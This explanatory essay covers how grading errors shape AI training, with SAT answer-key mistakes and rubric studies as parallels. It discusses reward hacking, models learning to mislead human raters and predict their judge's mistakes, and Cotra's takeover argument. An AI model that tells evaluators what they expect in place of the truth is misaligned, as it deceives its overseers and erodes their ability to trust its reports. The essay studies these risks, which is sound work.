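# When graders mark correct but unconventional answers wrong: human raters, reward models and systems more capable than their evaluators

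## How grades train AI systems, and how a correct answer gets marked wrong

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In a second phase, called post-training, the model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and developers use the scores to train the model to give answers like those that scored well. The grader may be a paid rater, a computer program or another model, and all three kinds make mistakes.

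One of those mistakes is marking a correct answer wrong because the grader expected a different one, which has long happened in schools and universities. A pupil can complain, but a model in training can't, and the mark changes the model whether it is right or wrong.

### Three sources of grades

Reinforcement learning uses grades to change a model. The model generates several answers, each answer gets a numerical grade called a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) name three sources of rewards: human feedback, verification and rubrics.

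Human feedback came first. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training needs far more grades than raters can supply, so developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices. This is a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, r, for each answer. The usual fit, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j:

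P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is correct, so if raters keep choosing a familiar wrong answer over a strange right one, the wrong one ends up with the higher score.

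In mathematics and programming, a verifier can check answers more directly, marking each one 1 or 0 without a model of human taste. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the common designs. An answer checker extracts the final answer from the response, tidies it up and tests whether it equals a reference answer. For code, the verifier runs the program against a set of tests. Both checks cost little to run and need no human, which explains much of their appeal.

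Medical advice and legal analysis have no single answer to match, so developers grade them with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a model acting as judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight available. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. On a rubric with one of each, an answer that misses only the major criterion scores 6/9, or 0.67. Some rubrics also give faults negative weights. In the version described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer earns credit for avoiding those faults.

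A language model can also write the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, used one to write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer. The rubric was likely to omit anything missing from that answer.

### From a grade to a push

In group relative policy optimization, a popular training method, the model (the "policy") writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the whole response, including its working, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

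Suppose the question is how likely a fair die is to land on an even number, the reference answer is "0.5", and the model writes four answers. A sound grader and a grader that compares characters would mark them as follows.

| Answer | Sound grader: reward | Sound grader: advantage | Character matcher: reward | Character matcher: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1/2 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
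| 1/3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2/3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The character matcher pushes "1/2" down exactly as hard as each of the two real mistakes. It also pushes those mistakes down less than the sound grader does, and pushes "0.5" up harder because correct marks are rarer when "1/2" is marked wrong.

Without the first answer, every remaining reward is 0, so no answer's reward differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical rewards give no training signal. Under this method, then, training discourages a rejected correct answer only when another answer in its group passes, and gives no signal when the rejected answer is the only correct one.

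### Wrong rejection and wrong acceptance

A grader that gives only right and wrong marks can produce four outcomes.

| | Grader marks it right | Grader marks it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection (false negative) |
| **Answer is incorrect** | Wrong acceptance (false positive) | Correct rejection |

Graders that give partial scores make the same two errors when they score a correct answer too low or an incorrect one too high. The wrong-rejection rate is usually the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, which can differ greatly from the share of rejections that are mistaken. Suppose a grader rejects 10 of 100 correct answers and all 10 incorrect ones. Its wrong-rejection rate is 10%, but half of its rejections are wrong.

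An error rate also doesn't show whether a grader's errors are random or systematic, which matters a great deal for training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, so every correct answer is equally likely to be marked wrong. Systematic errors depend on some other feature of the question or the answer. To study the difference, they built faults into a reliable checker for arithmetic problems. One fault gave no reward to correct answers that used a common formatting mark, and another gave full reward to any answer containing the word "Certainly".

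A model can learn to adapt to a grader's systematic errors but not to its random ones. If a grader consistently marks answers down for a formatting mark, or favors those that start with "Certainly", rewards will push the model to drop the mark or add the word. The character matcher in the die example makes a systematic error because it rejects "1/2" every time.

### Form, method and conclusion

An unconventional answer departs from what the grader expects, and it can do so in its form, its method or its conclusion.

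If the answer is "1/2" and the key has "0.5", the two differ only in form. They are the same number, which anyone can check with a calculator.

A correct answer that uses an unexpected method is harder to judge. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a seven-point marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that certain neighbouring coefficients are zero, and two for a closing lemma, which can be proved in either of two ways. A grader who followed the scheme strictly would take at least two points off a valid proof that didn't need the counting argument. Ma and colleagues told their human experts to treat the scheme as a guide to the expected method and to give credit for valid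 alternatives.

A correct answer can also contradict what experts believe. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science. An answer key written a month earlier would have listed the opposite conclusion as correct.

Whether a model can regain the marks with a correct answer depends on which of the three kinds of unconventional answer it gave. If it loses marks for "1/2", it can write "0.5", which is equally correct. If it loses marks for an unusual proof, it may be able to find the usual one, though perhaps not on a problem it can only solve the unusual way. If it loses marks for an unwelcome conclusion, it can regain them only by giving an incorrect answer.

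### Why graders reject correct answers

The simplest reason a correct answer gets marked wrong is a format mismatch. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took answers from mathematics test sets, rewrote them without changing their meaning, and ran them through four widely used checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. For one checker, spaces and punctuation, rather than difficult notation, caused 93% of the failures. It would accept an expression but reject the same one followed by a full stop.

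Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report faulty reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes a trial in which model graders marked physics answers using a deliberately false solution. In a distinct cluster of cases, they gave almost no marks to students who were right. But in the same trial, having the true solution brought every model's marking closer to that of human examiners. GPT-5.2's average error, for example, fell from 13.1% of the available marks to 8.3%.

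Without an answer key, the grader has to work the problem out and may get it wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to judge solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge got about two thirds of the problems right when it solved them itself. If it graded only by comparing solutions with its own answers, it would mark correct solutions to the other third wrong. In practice it may reject fewer, because following a good argument is usually easier than finding one.

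A grader may also simply favour what is familiar, a preference known as typicality bias.

The last cause is a rubric that doesn't allow for the approach the answer takes. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model given the instructor's solution graded students' proofs, and it sometimes gave a lower mark because the student's approach differed a lot from the instructor's. Tkachenko and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the model that extends their rubrics not to add criteria too specific to one approach.

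Looser instructions, though, help only graders that can tell a valid alternative from a merely plausible one. Ma and colleagues had several models grade proofs under three sets of instructions: one allowed credit for valid alternatives, one penalised any departure from the marking scheme, and one gave only minimal guidance. OpenAI's o3, the strongest grader they tried, matched the experts almost exactly on average when it could credit alternatives, and marked about 0.3 of a point too low (out of seven) when it could not. Two weaker graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, did better under the strict instructions because they otherwise gave too much credit.

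### Graders weaker than the system

That becomes a serious difficulty once the system is more capable than its grader. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. The term originally had a milder meaning, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of what a task requires. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers both senses and describes the training challenge as getting a reliable reward when supervision is scarce or less capable than the system.

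Researchers can study this before systems overtake every expert by using a design called sandwiching. They choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people supervise the model without expert help, and the specialists then judge how well the supervision worked. In a simplified trial by Bowman and colleagues, which used answer keys instead of specialists, people who questioned an unreliable chatbot did better on hard multiple-choice tests than the chatbot alone or the same people without it. The design requires specialists or an answer key more reliable than the model, and there may be neither once models surpass the best experts.

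Grading errors matter more when the grader is weak, for two reasons. An able grader can work through a strange answer, while a weak one has to rely on the key, the rubric or how familiar the answer looks. Training also teaches the model to exploit the grader's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues trained a model that started slightly below its judge's level in mathematics and soon passed it. When the judge had no help, the model's reward kept rising while the share of its answers that were correct fell. The model had learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, which the researchers could see because they had held back the true answers for checking. Even with those answers, wrong rejections would be harder to notice, because their effect, if any, is that the model stops giving the rejected answer.

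Weak graders cost much less to run than strong ones. Plesner and colleagues report that grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when they ran their tests, and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B. Methods for strengthening a weak grader exist, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

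There are four main views on how much this matters. Critics of school and university exams hold that fixed answer keys and rubrics mark down the most able students. A related view in AI safety is that training on a weaker judge's grades rewards what the judge expects. A third view, opposed to both, is that learners outgrow their graders' mistakes. The fourth is that strict marking is worthwhile even though it loses some good answers. The disagreement depends on three questions of fact: whether graders reject more correct answers as the work gets harder for them to judge, whether learners stop attempting what graders reject, and whether anyone can later find and reverse wrong rejections.

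## The view that fixed answer keys and rubrics mark down the ablest students

The mathematician Banesh Hoffmann set out the classic version of this view in *The Tyranny of Testing* (1962), which attacked the multiple-choice tests that American schools and colleges used to select students. Hoffmann argued that these tests penalise candidates who notice something the question writer missed. An average candidate picks the intended answer and moves on, but a more thoughtful one may see that a second option is also right, or that none of them is, and then has to guess what the writer was thinking.

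His opening example was a letter to *The Times* of London. A father wrote that his son's school entrance exam had asked which was the odd one out among cricket, football, billiards and hockey. The father said billiards, because it is an indoor game. A colleague said football, because the players don't hit the ball with an implement, and a neighbour said cricket, because in the other games the aim is to get the ball into a net. Each answer has a decent reason, but a marker who sees only a ticked box can't tell what the child's reason was.

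The journalist David Owen (1985), in *Tempting the Medicine Freaks*, made a similar complaint about the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which wrote the SAT, an American college admissions test. In one question on its French test, a clumsy waiter spills soup in a customer's lap, and the student has to choose what the customer exclaims. The keyed answer was a reproach to the waiter for not paying attention. Owen thought he would be more likely to praise the soup or ask for a spoon. He wrote that bright students sometimes have trouble with ETS tests because they see possibilities the test writers missed, and that the traditional advice to them is to work quickly and not think too hard.

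A defender of the test can dismiss Owen's example because no fact determines what a soaked diner would say. A geometry question provided much better evidence for Hoffmann's argument in 1980, because the number of faces on a solid can be proved.

### The pyramid question

In October 1980, about 830,000 high school students took the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test (PSAT), a preparatory version of the SAT. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* reproduces question 44, which showed a tetrahedron, ABCD, with four triangular faces, and a pyramid, EFGHI, with a square base and four triangular sides. All the triangles were equilateral and the same size. Students had to say how many faces would be exposed if someone placed face ABC on face EFG with the corners matching. The options ran from five to nine.

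The keyed answer was seven. The two solids have nine faces between them, and joining them hides two.

The correct answer is five, because two of the tetrahedron's faces end up in the same plane as two of the pyramid's. Any two faces of a regular tetrahedron meet at about 70.5°, the angle whose cosine is 1/3. Neighbouring triangular sides of this pyramid meet at about 109.5°, the angle whose cosine is −1/3. These angles add up to exactly 180°, so where a face of the tetrahedron meets a triangular side of the pyramid, along edges EF and EG, the two triangles form a single rhombus. Along the third edge, FG, the tetrahedron meets the square base at a combined angle of about 125°, so those two faces stay separate. The combined solid has one square face, two rhombuses and two triangles.

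A reader's comment on *Tetrahedron Problems* (2011), a blog post by the mathematician Khovanova, suggests a way to see this without trigonometry. Two of the square pyramids stand side by side on a table with their bases sharing an edge, and a straight line joins their tips. The tips are one edge-length apart, so the gap between the pyramids is a regular tetrahedron. The front faces of the two pyramids lie in one plane, because they rise from the same line on the table at the same slope. The tetrahedron's front face lies in that plane too, because all three of its corners do. The back faces line up in the same way.

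Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old at Cocoa Beach High School in Florida, had answered five. ETS told him he had got 48 of the 50 mathematics questions right, and, according to Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids*, he built a model to prove that he deserved credit for this one too. ETS accepted his answer. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reported that this changed almost 250,000 scores and cost $110,000. The same reader of Khovanova's blog recalled that ETS didn't take credit away from the students who had answered seven. The question had also appeared on an SAT in 1979, and Math Lair reports that ETS raised the scores of students who had taken that test as juniors but not as seniors, presumably because colleges had already decided whether to admit the seniors.

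Lawrence Denenberg, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, then found an argument for eight faces. He put the tetrahedron inside the pyramid instead of beside it. It doesn't quite fit, so part of it sticks out through the square base. The resulting solid has the pyramid's five faces, with a piece missing from the base, and three more from the part of the tetrahedron that sticks out.

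James Braswell, a spokesman for ETS, told The Harvard Crimson that this answer was also correct, but that ETS wouldn't revise the scores again to give credit for it. He said the test was for the general student, not for mathematics professors or graduate students.

Braswell's position is more reasonable than it sounds, because physical solids can't pass through each other and a student who chose eight was far more likely to have miscounted than to have thought of Denenberg's construction. But before Lowen produced his model, someone at ETS could have made a similar argument about students who chose five.

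### Why the statistics gave no warning

Testing companies check questions with item analysis, which compares students' answers to one question with their scores on the whole test. A question looks sound if strong students tend to choose the keyed answer and weak students tend to choose the others, but the key may be wrong if many strong students choose the same other option.

Howard Wainer, a statistician at ETS, looked at how the PSAT students had answered the pyramid question. He concluded in *Pyramid Power* (Wainer, 1981) that even with almost 830,000 students, detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the mistake.

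Some invented test scores show how that can happen. Suppose that in every 1,000 students, ten realise that the faces merge, and these ten average 48 out of 50 on the test. Another 290 choose five because they miscounted, and they average 25. The whole group that chose five then averages about 25.8. If the students who chose seven average 33, the key looks fine, because the ten who understood the question barely raise their group's average. The group of 300 is about the right size, since ETS changed the scores of roughly 30% of the students.

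Khovanova passes on a rumour that students who gave the right answer tended to do worse on the test as a whole. Whether or not that is true, Wainer's finding means that the students who chose five can't have stood out as unusually strong. This supports Hoffmann's complaint that testers defended doubtful questions with statistics instead of arguments, since the statistics would not have exposed a plainly wrong key. But it also weakens the claim that the key marked down the ablest students. If most of them had answered five, the analysis should have shown it, so most probably chose seven and got the mark. The key seems to have denied a mark to a few exceptional students, and to a great many others who reached five by miscounting.

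A question can also look good in an item analysis for the wrong reason. *Item discrimination* (1988) warns against treating the questions that best separate high scorers from low scorers as the best questions on a test. Such a question may be measuring something else that high scorers tend to have, and the paper gives test-taking skill as one example. If strong students are better at guessing what a question's author wants, a question that depends on such guessing will separate them well from weaker students.

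Owen found a related problem in delta, ETS's measure of difficulty, which rises as fewer students get a question right. A high delta can mean that a question is hard or that it is ambiguous. Owen is hostile to ETS, but his evidence comes from its own confidential review notes for the May 1982 SAT, which he obtained through a court case. One question took the phoenix as a symbol of immortality. A reviewer pointed out that, strictly speaking, the phoenix symbolises death and rebirth. Another wrote that she would be more inclined to defend the question if its delta were higher. ETS left the question unchanged.

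### Other keys that failed

A question on the October 1980 SAT closely fits Hoffmann's description. Students had to find the row of numbers that contained the square of one integer and the cube of a different one. The keyed row contained 9 and 8, which are 3² and 2³. Most people would reject another row, which contained 4 and 8, because these are 2² and 2³ and the question asked for different integers. Michael Galligan, a 17-year-old in New York, noticed that 4 is also the square of −2, so this row was also correct. According to Math Lair, ETS then raised about 20,000 of the 87,000 scores in New York State by an average of 10 points, and between 40 and 50 more students won state scholarships.

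The SAT given on May 1, 1982 included a question with no correct option. It asked how many revolutions a small circle makes as it rolls around the outside of a circle with three times its radius, before its centre returns to its starting point. The intended answer was three, because the large circumference is three times the small one, but the right answer is four. If the small circle has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius 3r + r = 4r, covering a distance of 2π × 4r. A rolling circle turns once for every 2πr that its centre travels, so it makes four turns.

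A student who worked this out could get the mark only by giving an answer they knew was wrong. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reported that three students in New York had separately proved the mistake, and that the College Board was rescoring the tests without the question. It was the fourth SAT error discovered in two years.

The intended answer can be defended. *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* (Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers, 1983) pointed out that the question never specified a frame of reference, and an observer who turns with the line joining the two centres would count three revolutions. The study covered more than 100,000 students and found that almost no one had noticed the omission.

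Questions about language are harder to judge because experts disagree about usage. *PSAT scores raised to fix error* (Li, 2003) reports that in 2003 the College Board dropped a question from the writing section of the previous year's PSAT after Kevin Keegan, a Maryland teacher, challenged it. Almost 500,000 scores went up as a result. *Can You Solve This Pearson Test Question* (Ravitch, 2018) quotes a columnist who got a question about the most precise way to revise a sentence wrong. He sent it to Mary Norris, a celebrated copy editor at *The New Yorker*, without telling her what had happened, and she was stumped. This suggests that knowing more about English didn't help much, though it doesn't prove the key wrong.

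### Essays and rubrics

Many critics thought the remedy was to have students write. The historian Jacques Barzun, in an essay also called *The Tyranny of Testing*, complained that multiple-choice tests break knowledge into pieces and require students only to sort them. He argued that ability shows in the extent and coherence of a whole answer. An essay also lets students explain why billiards is the odd one out.

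Essay markers now often work from a rubric, a common set of criteria meant to stop a student's grade from depending on who reads the work. Critics of rubrics argue that this consistency has drawbacks.

Alfie Kohn, a writer on education, argued in *The Trouble with Rubrics* (2006) that agreement between markers is worth little if they reach it by giving up their own judgement. Maja Wilson, who taught high school English, made a fuller case in *Rethinking Rubrics in Writing Assessment* (2006). She argued that a rubric fixes what a reader may value before anyone has read the essay, although good writing often affects readers in ways nobody listed beforehand.

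The Australian assessment scholar Royce Sadler made the most careful version of the argument in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009). Markers sometimes find a piece of work brilliant overall even though it doesn't score brilliantly on the separate criteria. Sadler thought the overall impression might well be sounder than the scores. Work can be good because of how its parts fit together, which a sum of separate scores leaves out. It can also be good because of something that only becomes relevant once a particular student has done it. A marker who notices such a thing has to ignore it or depart from the criteria the students were told to meet.

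These arguments come from experience, and little experimental evidence existed to test them. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) provided some from Western Australia's state writing test. About 200 raters a year scored stories by some 87,000 children on nine criteria, including spelling, vocabulary and text organisation. Most of the criteria used the same 0 to 7 scale.

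The total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals a child gets with all 1s, all 2s or all 3s. They should have spread out smoothly, as they did in reading and mathematics. About 55% of the children each received the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria.

Humphry and Heldsinger first tested the obvious explanation, a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a story influences every score. They had nine raters score each story, each on a different criterion and without knowing the others' scores, but the pattern persisted. They then found that some of the rubric's criteria overlapped. A child who wrote a story with a beginning and a complication earned a 2 for form, and had almost by definition connected two ideas, which earned a 2 for organisation. Rewriting those descriptions helped only a little.

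The test's developers solved the problem by giving up the grid. They read about 100 stories and, for each criterion, wrote as many levels as they could tell apart. Vocabulary ended up with seven levels and paragraphing with three. The bunching had appeared in each of the five years before the change and in none of the three years after it. Since these were whole year groups from the same school system, a change in the children is very unlikely to explain the difference.

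The old rubric forced raters to make distinctions they couldn't see on some criteria and kept them from making distinctions they could see on others. A child with striking ideas and clumsy paragraphs should get a high score for ideas and a low score for paragraphing, but the grid pushed the two scores together. The usual check, an index of reliability, didn't reveal the problem here either. It was about 0.96 for the old rubric and about 0.94 for the new one, and Humphry and Heldsinger point out that repetitive scoring inflates this kind of figure.

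The study only partly supports Kohn and Wilson, though, because it found fault with a common rubric layout but fixed the problem with a better rubric. In a separate study, 20 judges ranked stories by comparing them in pairs, with no criteria to add up, and their results correlated at 0.92 with scores from the new rubric. If rubrics were bound to miss what makes writing good, the two sets of results should have differed more than that. A high correlation across a whole set of stories could still hide disagreement about a few brilliant but unusual ones, which are the cases that worried Sadler.

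No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* is closer to the complaint about able students. The company, which runs writing assessments for schools, had collected about 4,000 essays on the Battle of Hastings, and teachers and AI models had judged them by overall quality. It then had an AI model identify and check every factual claim in a sample of the essays. Essays with more false statements got better scores on average, although the company had expected better essays to be slightly more accurate.

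One of the highest-scoring essays put the Battle of Hastings in February 1066 instead of October, while one of the lowest-scoring had no factual errors but was very short. Pupils who write and attempt more have more chances to make mistakes, and a pupil who doesn't know the date can avoid losing a mark by leaving it out. No More Marking concludes that a rubric with heavy penalties for errors favours short, safe essays, and that pupils and teachers soon adapt to it.

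The post doesn't give the strength of the correlation, and the company sells the kind of overall judgement it recommends. The errors were real, so the example shows how a strict marker can be right to take marks off for each one and still put two essays in the wrong order, which is a different failing from marking a correct answer wrong.

### What a marker has to know

Critics who want markers to use their judgement assume that the markers have good judgement. In *Content Knowledge for Teaching* (2008), Deborah Ball, Mark Thames and Geoffrey Phelps argued that mathematics teachers need a kind of mathematical knowledge that other educated adults, who can do the same sums, rarely have to use. They called it specialised content knowledge, and one of its uses is working out whether a pupil's unfamiliar method is valid.

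Most schools teach pupils to subtract 168 from 307 by borrowing from the next column. A pupil might instead go column by column without borrowing, write −1, −60 and 200, and add them to get 139, which is correct. The teacher then has to decide whether the method is valid or the pupil got lucky. The method is valid because 307 is 300 + 0 + 7 and 168 is 100 + 60 + 8, and subtracting the parts separately and adding the results always gives the same total as subtracting the whole.

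Another pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. That answer is also right, but the method is invalid, since it would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A marker who looks only at final answers will pass both pupils, and one who insists on the standard method will fail both. To tell them apart, the marker has to work out why each method gave the right answer, and may have a hundred more scripts to mark.

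Here the critics' case depends most on who does the marking. An expert with time to think can credit the strange subtraction but not the crossed-out sixes. A marker without that knowledge may do less damage by following the scheme, as some of the weaker model graders did in Ma and colleagues' trial. Ball, Thames and Phelps described the knowledge that teachers need but didn't count how often teachers who lack it reject a valid method.

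### The missing rate

Nobody else seems to have counted faulty answer keys either, and this is the biggest gap in the critics' case. The famous examples are questions that someone challenged successfully, so they can't show how many faulty keys went unchallenged.

Counts of withdrawn questions have the same weakness. *Will This Year's PSAT Get a Perfect Score?*, by the test-preparation company Compass, found that the College Board dropped a question from only one PSAT form across 26 test dates between 2005 and 2014. From 2015 to 2017, after a redesign, four of eight new forms had errors in the mathematics section. The test may have got much worse, or the College Board may have got better at catching mistakes. The count also includes printing errors, which are unrelated to able students seeing more in a question than its writer intended.

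Ravitch (2013), in *Atlanta Journal Constitution Testing Errors Widespread*, describes a much larger review, a newspaper's year-long investigation of school tests that drew on statistical reports about more than 92,000 questions given to students in 42 states and Washington, D.C. It found that wrong scores had initially kept some students from receiving diplomas or places in special programmes, which is good evidence of harm. But Wainer had shown that item statistics can miss a faulty key completely, so these reports can't reliably find other questions like the pyramid one.

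A proper estimate would need experts to solve a random sample of questions without seeing the key, and to re-mark a random sample of rejected essays and proofs. It would also have to compare students of different ability, because the critics say that the ablest lose most, and even a high rate of faulty questions wouldn't show that. Lowen, for example, lost a mark for a correct answer to the pyramid question but still scored 48 out of 50.

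## The view that training on a weaker judge rewards what the judge expects

On the 1982 SAT, a student who knew that the small circle turns four times had to pick an answer they knew was wrong to get the mark. A model in training may meet thousands of questions like that, where a student meets one or two, and every mark changes the model a little. The worry in AI safety is that such a model will learn to give the answer its judge expects instead of the best answer it can find. Those two answers differ more often as the model becomes more capable than the judge.

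### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the argument its best-known form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For any plan, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a person watches the predicted video and decides whether the diamond looks safe. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera kept showing it. To predict that video correctly, the system has to take the tampering into account, so the information is somewhere in its computation, but the person sees only a video with the diamond still in place.

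An obvious remedy is to train the system to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases people can't check. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways for a model to do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the system's internal representation of the vault into human terms. If the system tracks what is at every point in the room, the translator finds the diamond and reports its location. A "human simulator" uses only the plan and the video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the person would be right. If the diamond has been stolen but the video would fool the person, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

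Whenever a judge marks answers, there is the same choice between a truthful policy, which corresponds to the translator, and a policy that predicts the judge's answers, which corresponds to the simulator. Suppose the judge is wrong about 8 of 100 questions, and the model can answer all 100 correctly and predict the judge's mistakes.

| | Marks where the judge is right (92 questions) | Marks where the judge is mistaken (8 questions) | Total marks | Correct answers |
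|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful policy | 92 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| Judge-predicting policy | 92 | 8 | 100 | 92 |

Both policies give the same answers to the 92 questions and get the same marks, so only the other 8 affect which policy training favors. On those, the judge rejects a correct answer and accepts an incorrect one. Suppose the model writes four answers to one of those 8 questions, two truthful and two judge-predicting. Under group relative policy optimization, each truthful answer gets an advantage of −1 and each judge-predicting answer gets +1. A better judge narrows the gap between the policies' scores but doesn't reverse it. If the judge makes one mistake in 100, the truthful policy scores 99 and the judge-predicting policy still scores 100.

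*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) extended the argument to a model that learns many kinds of work from human feedback. Cotra wrote that when the evaluators are wrong and the model knows better, it will predictably earn less reward for honesty than for telling them what they believe. She imagined the Catholic Church training such a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for lying about this, or at least softening it, than for being candid. She thought it would be very surprising if a modern company's evaluators had no beliefs of the same kind.

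Better evaluators would make fewer mistakes, but in Cotra's view the model would then gain by exploiting their remaining biases. Honesty could tie for the highest reward only if training never put the model in a situation where it could tell that dishonesty would earn more. She worried that a model trained this way would have learned some strategy other than honesty, and that nobody could be sure what that strategy would lead to once the model had real power. She didn't consider white lies to evaluators catastrophic in themselves, since students and employees tell them all the time.

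### What the argument needs

The judge's mistakes have to be systematic, because a model can't adapt to random ones. If the judge knew all 100 answers but made random mistakes on 8, both policies would give the correct answer every time and score 92 on average.

Real models will have partial knowledge of their judge's mistakes. If the judge holds a particular wrong answer with probability p, and otherwise holds the right one, the truthful answer scores 1 − p on average and the wrong one scores p. Giving the wrong answer therefore raises the average score only when p is above one half. If the judge makes 8 mistakes and a truthful model scores 92, a model that spots 6 of the mistakes but wrongly suspects 4 others scores 92 + 6 − 4 = 94. One that spots 3 and wrongly suspects 5 scores 90, which is worse than being truthful. The incentive therefore appears only when a model understands its judge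 fairly well. Cotra expects capable models to reach that level, and compares them to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking.

The judge also has to stay convinced of the mistake. Daniel Lowen got his mark for the pyramid question because he built a model and showed it to ETS. A truthful answer with a persuasive argument may also change the judge's mind, which would remove the mistake from the calculation. A judge who is unsure can decline to give a mark. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative, and training a second model to point out how the person might be wrong. If those warnings led the judge to abstain on all 8 questions, each policy would score 92 out of 92.

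Training also has to find the judge-predicting policy. Cotra defines "incentivized" to mean only that a pattern of behaviour would earn more reward, leaving open whether training would discover it. As in the die example, a rejected correct answer becomes less likely only if the model also sometimes gives an answer that the judge accepts. The model is likely to do so when the judge holds a popular misconception, which will have appeared often in the text the model learned from, and less likely when the mistake is peculiar to one judge.

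When two policies earn the same marks, the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn. If the truthful one is easier, Christiano and colleagues argue, training could tolerate some mistakes. A model that needed only 10,000 examples to learn truthful reporting could still learn it with an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also consider a case with a billion examples, which would require an error rate of about one in a billion. Either standard is far stricter than 8 in 100, though they thought people might meet it on questions chosen for their clear answers.

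They spent most of the report on the danger that a model would learn to predict the judge even if the judge marked every answer correctly, because predicting a person might take less computation than translating a much larger model of the world. They thought the judge's mistakes were a less difficult part of the problem and discussed them in an appendix, with several promising remedies. They noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, took the mistakes more seriously and expected them to cause trouble in sufficiently powerful systems.

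Later proposals for favouring the truthful policy had problems too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards a model for giving more variable answers, because someone who sees only the video would tend to give the same answer in many different situations. A model that predicts the judge could earn this reward by using information beyond the video as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible. Its answers would then vary without being any more truthful.

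### An early experiment and its flaws

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known attempt to observe the effect in people. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Reward models supplied the grades for this task. In the other, the model wrote a program. The researchers noticed that their raters usually tried only a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

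The researchers then hired people to judge answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each reading answer and 10 for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points in programming, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the reward model built for the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the passage. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the raters' tests.

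For a while, researchers cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Others then examined the code and found serious problems. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), but in training the model got only the first few hundred, which usually weren't enough to answer the question. The reward models didn't get the passage at all, so they couldn't check arguments against it.

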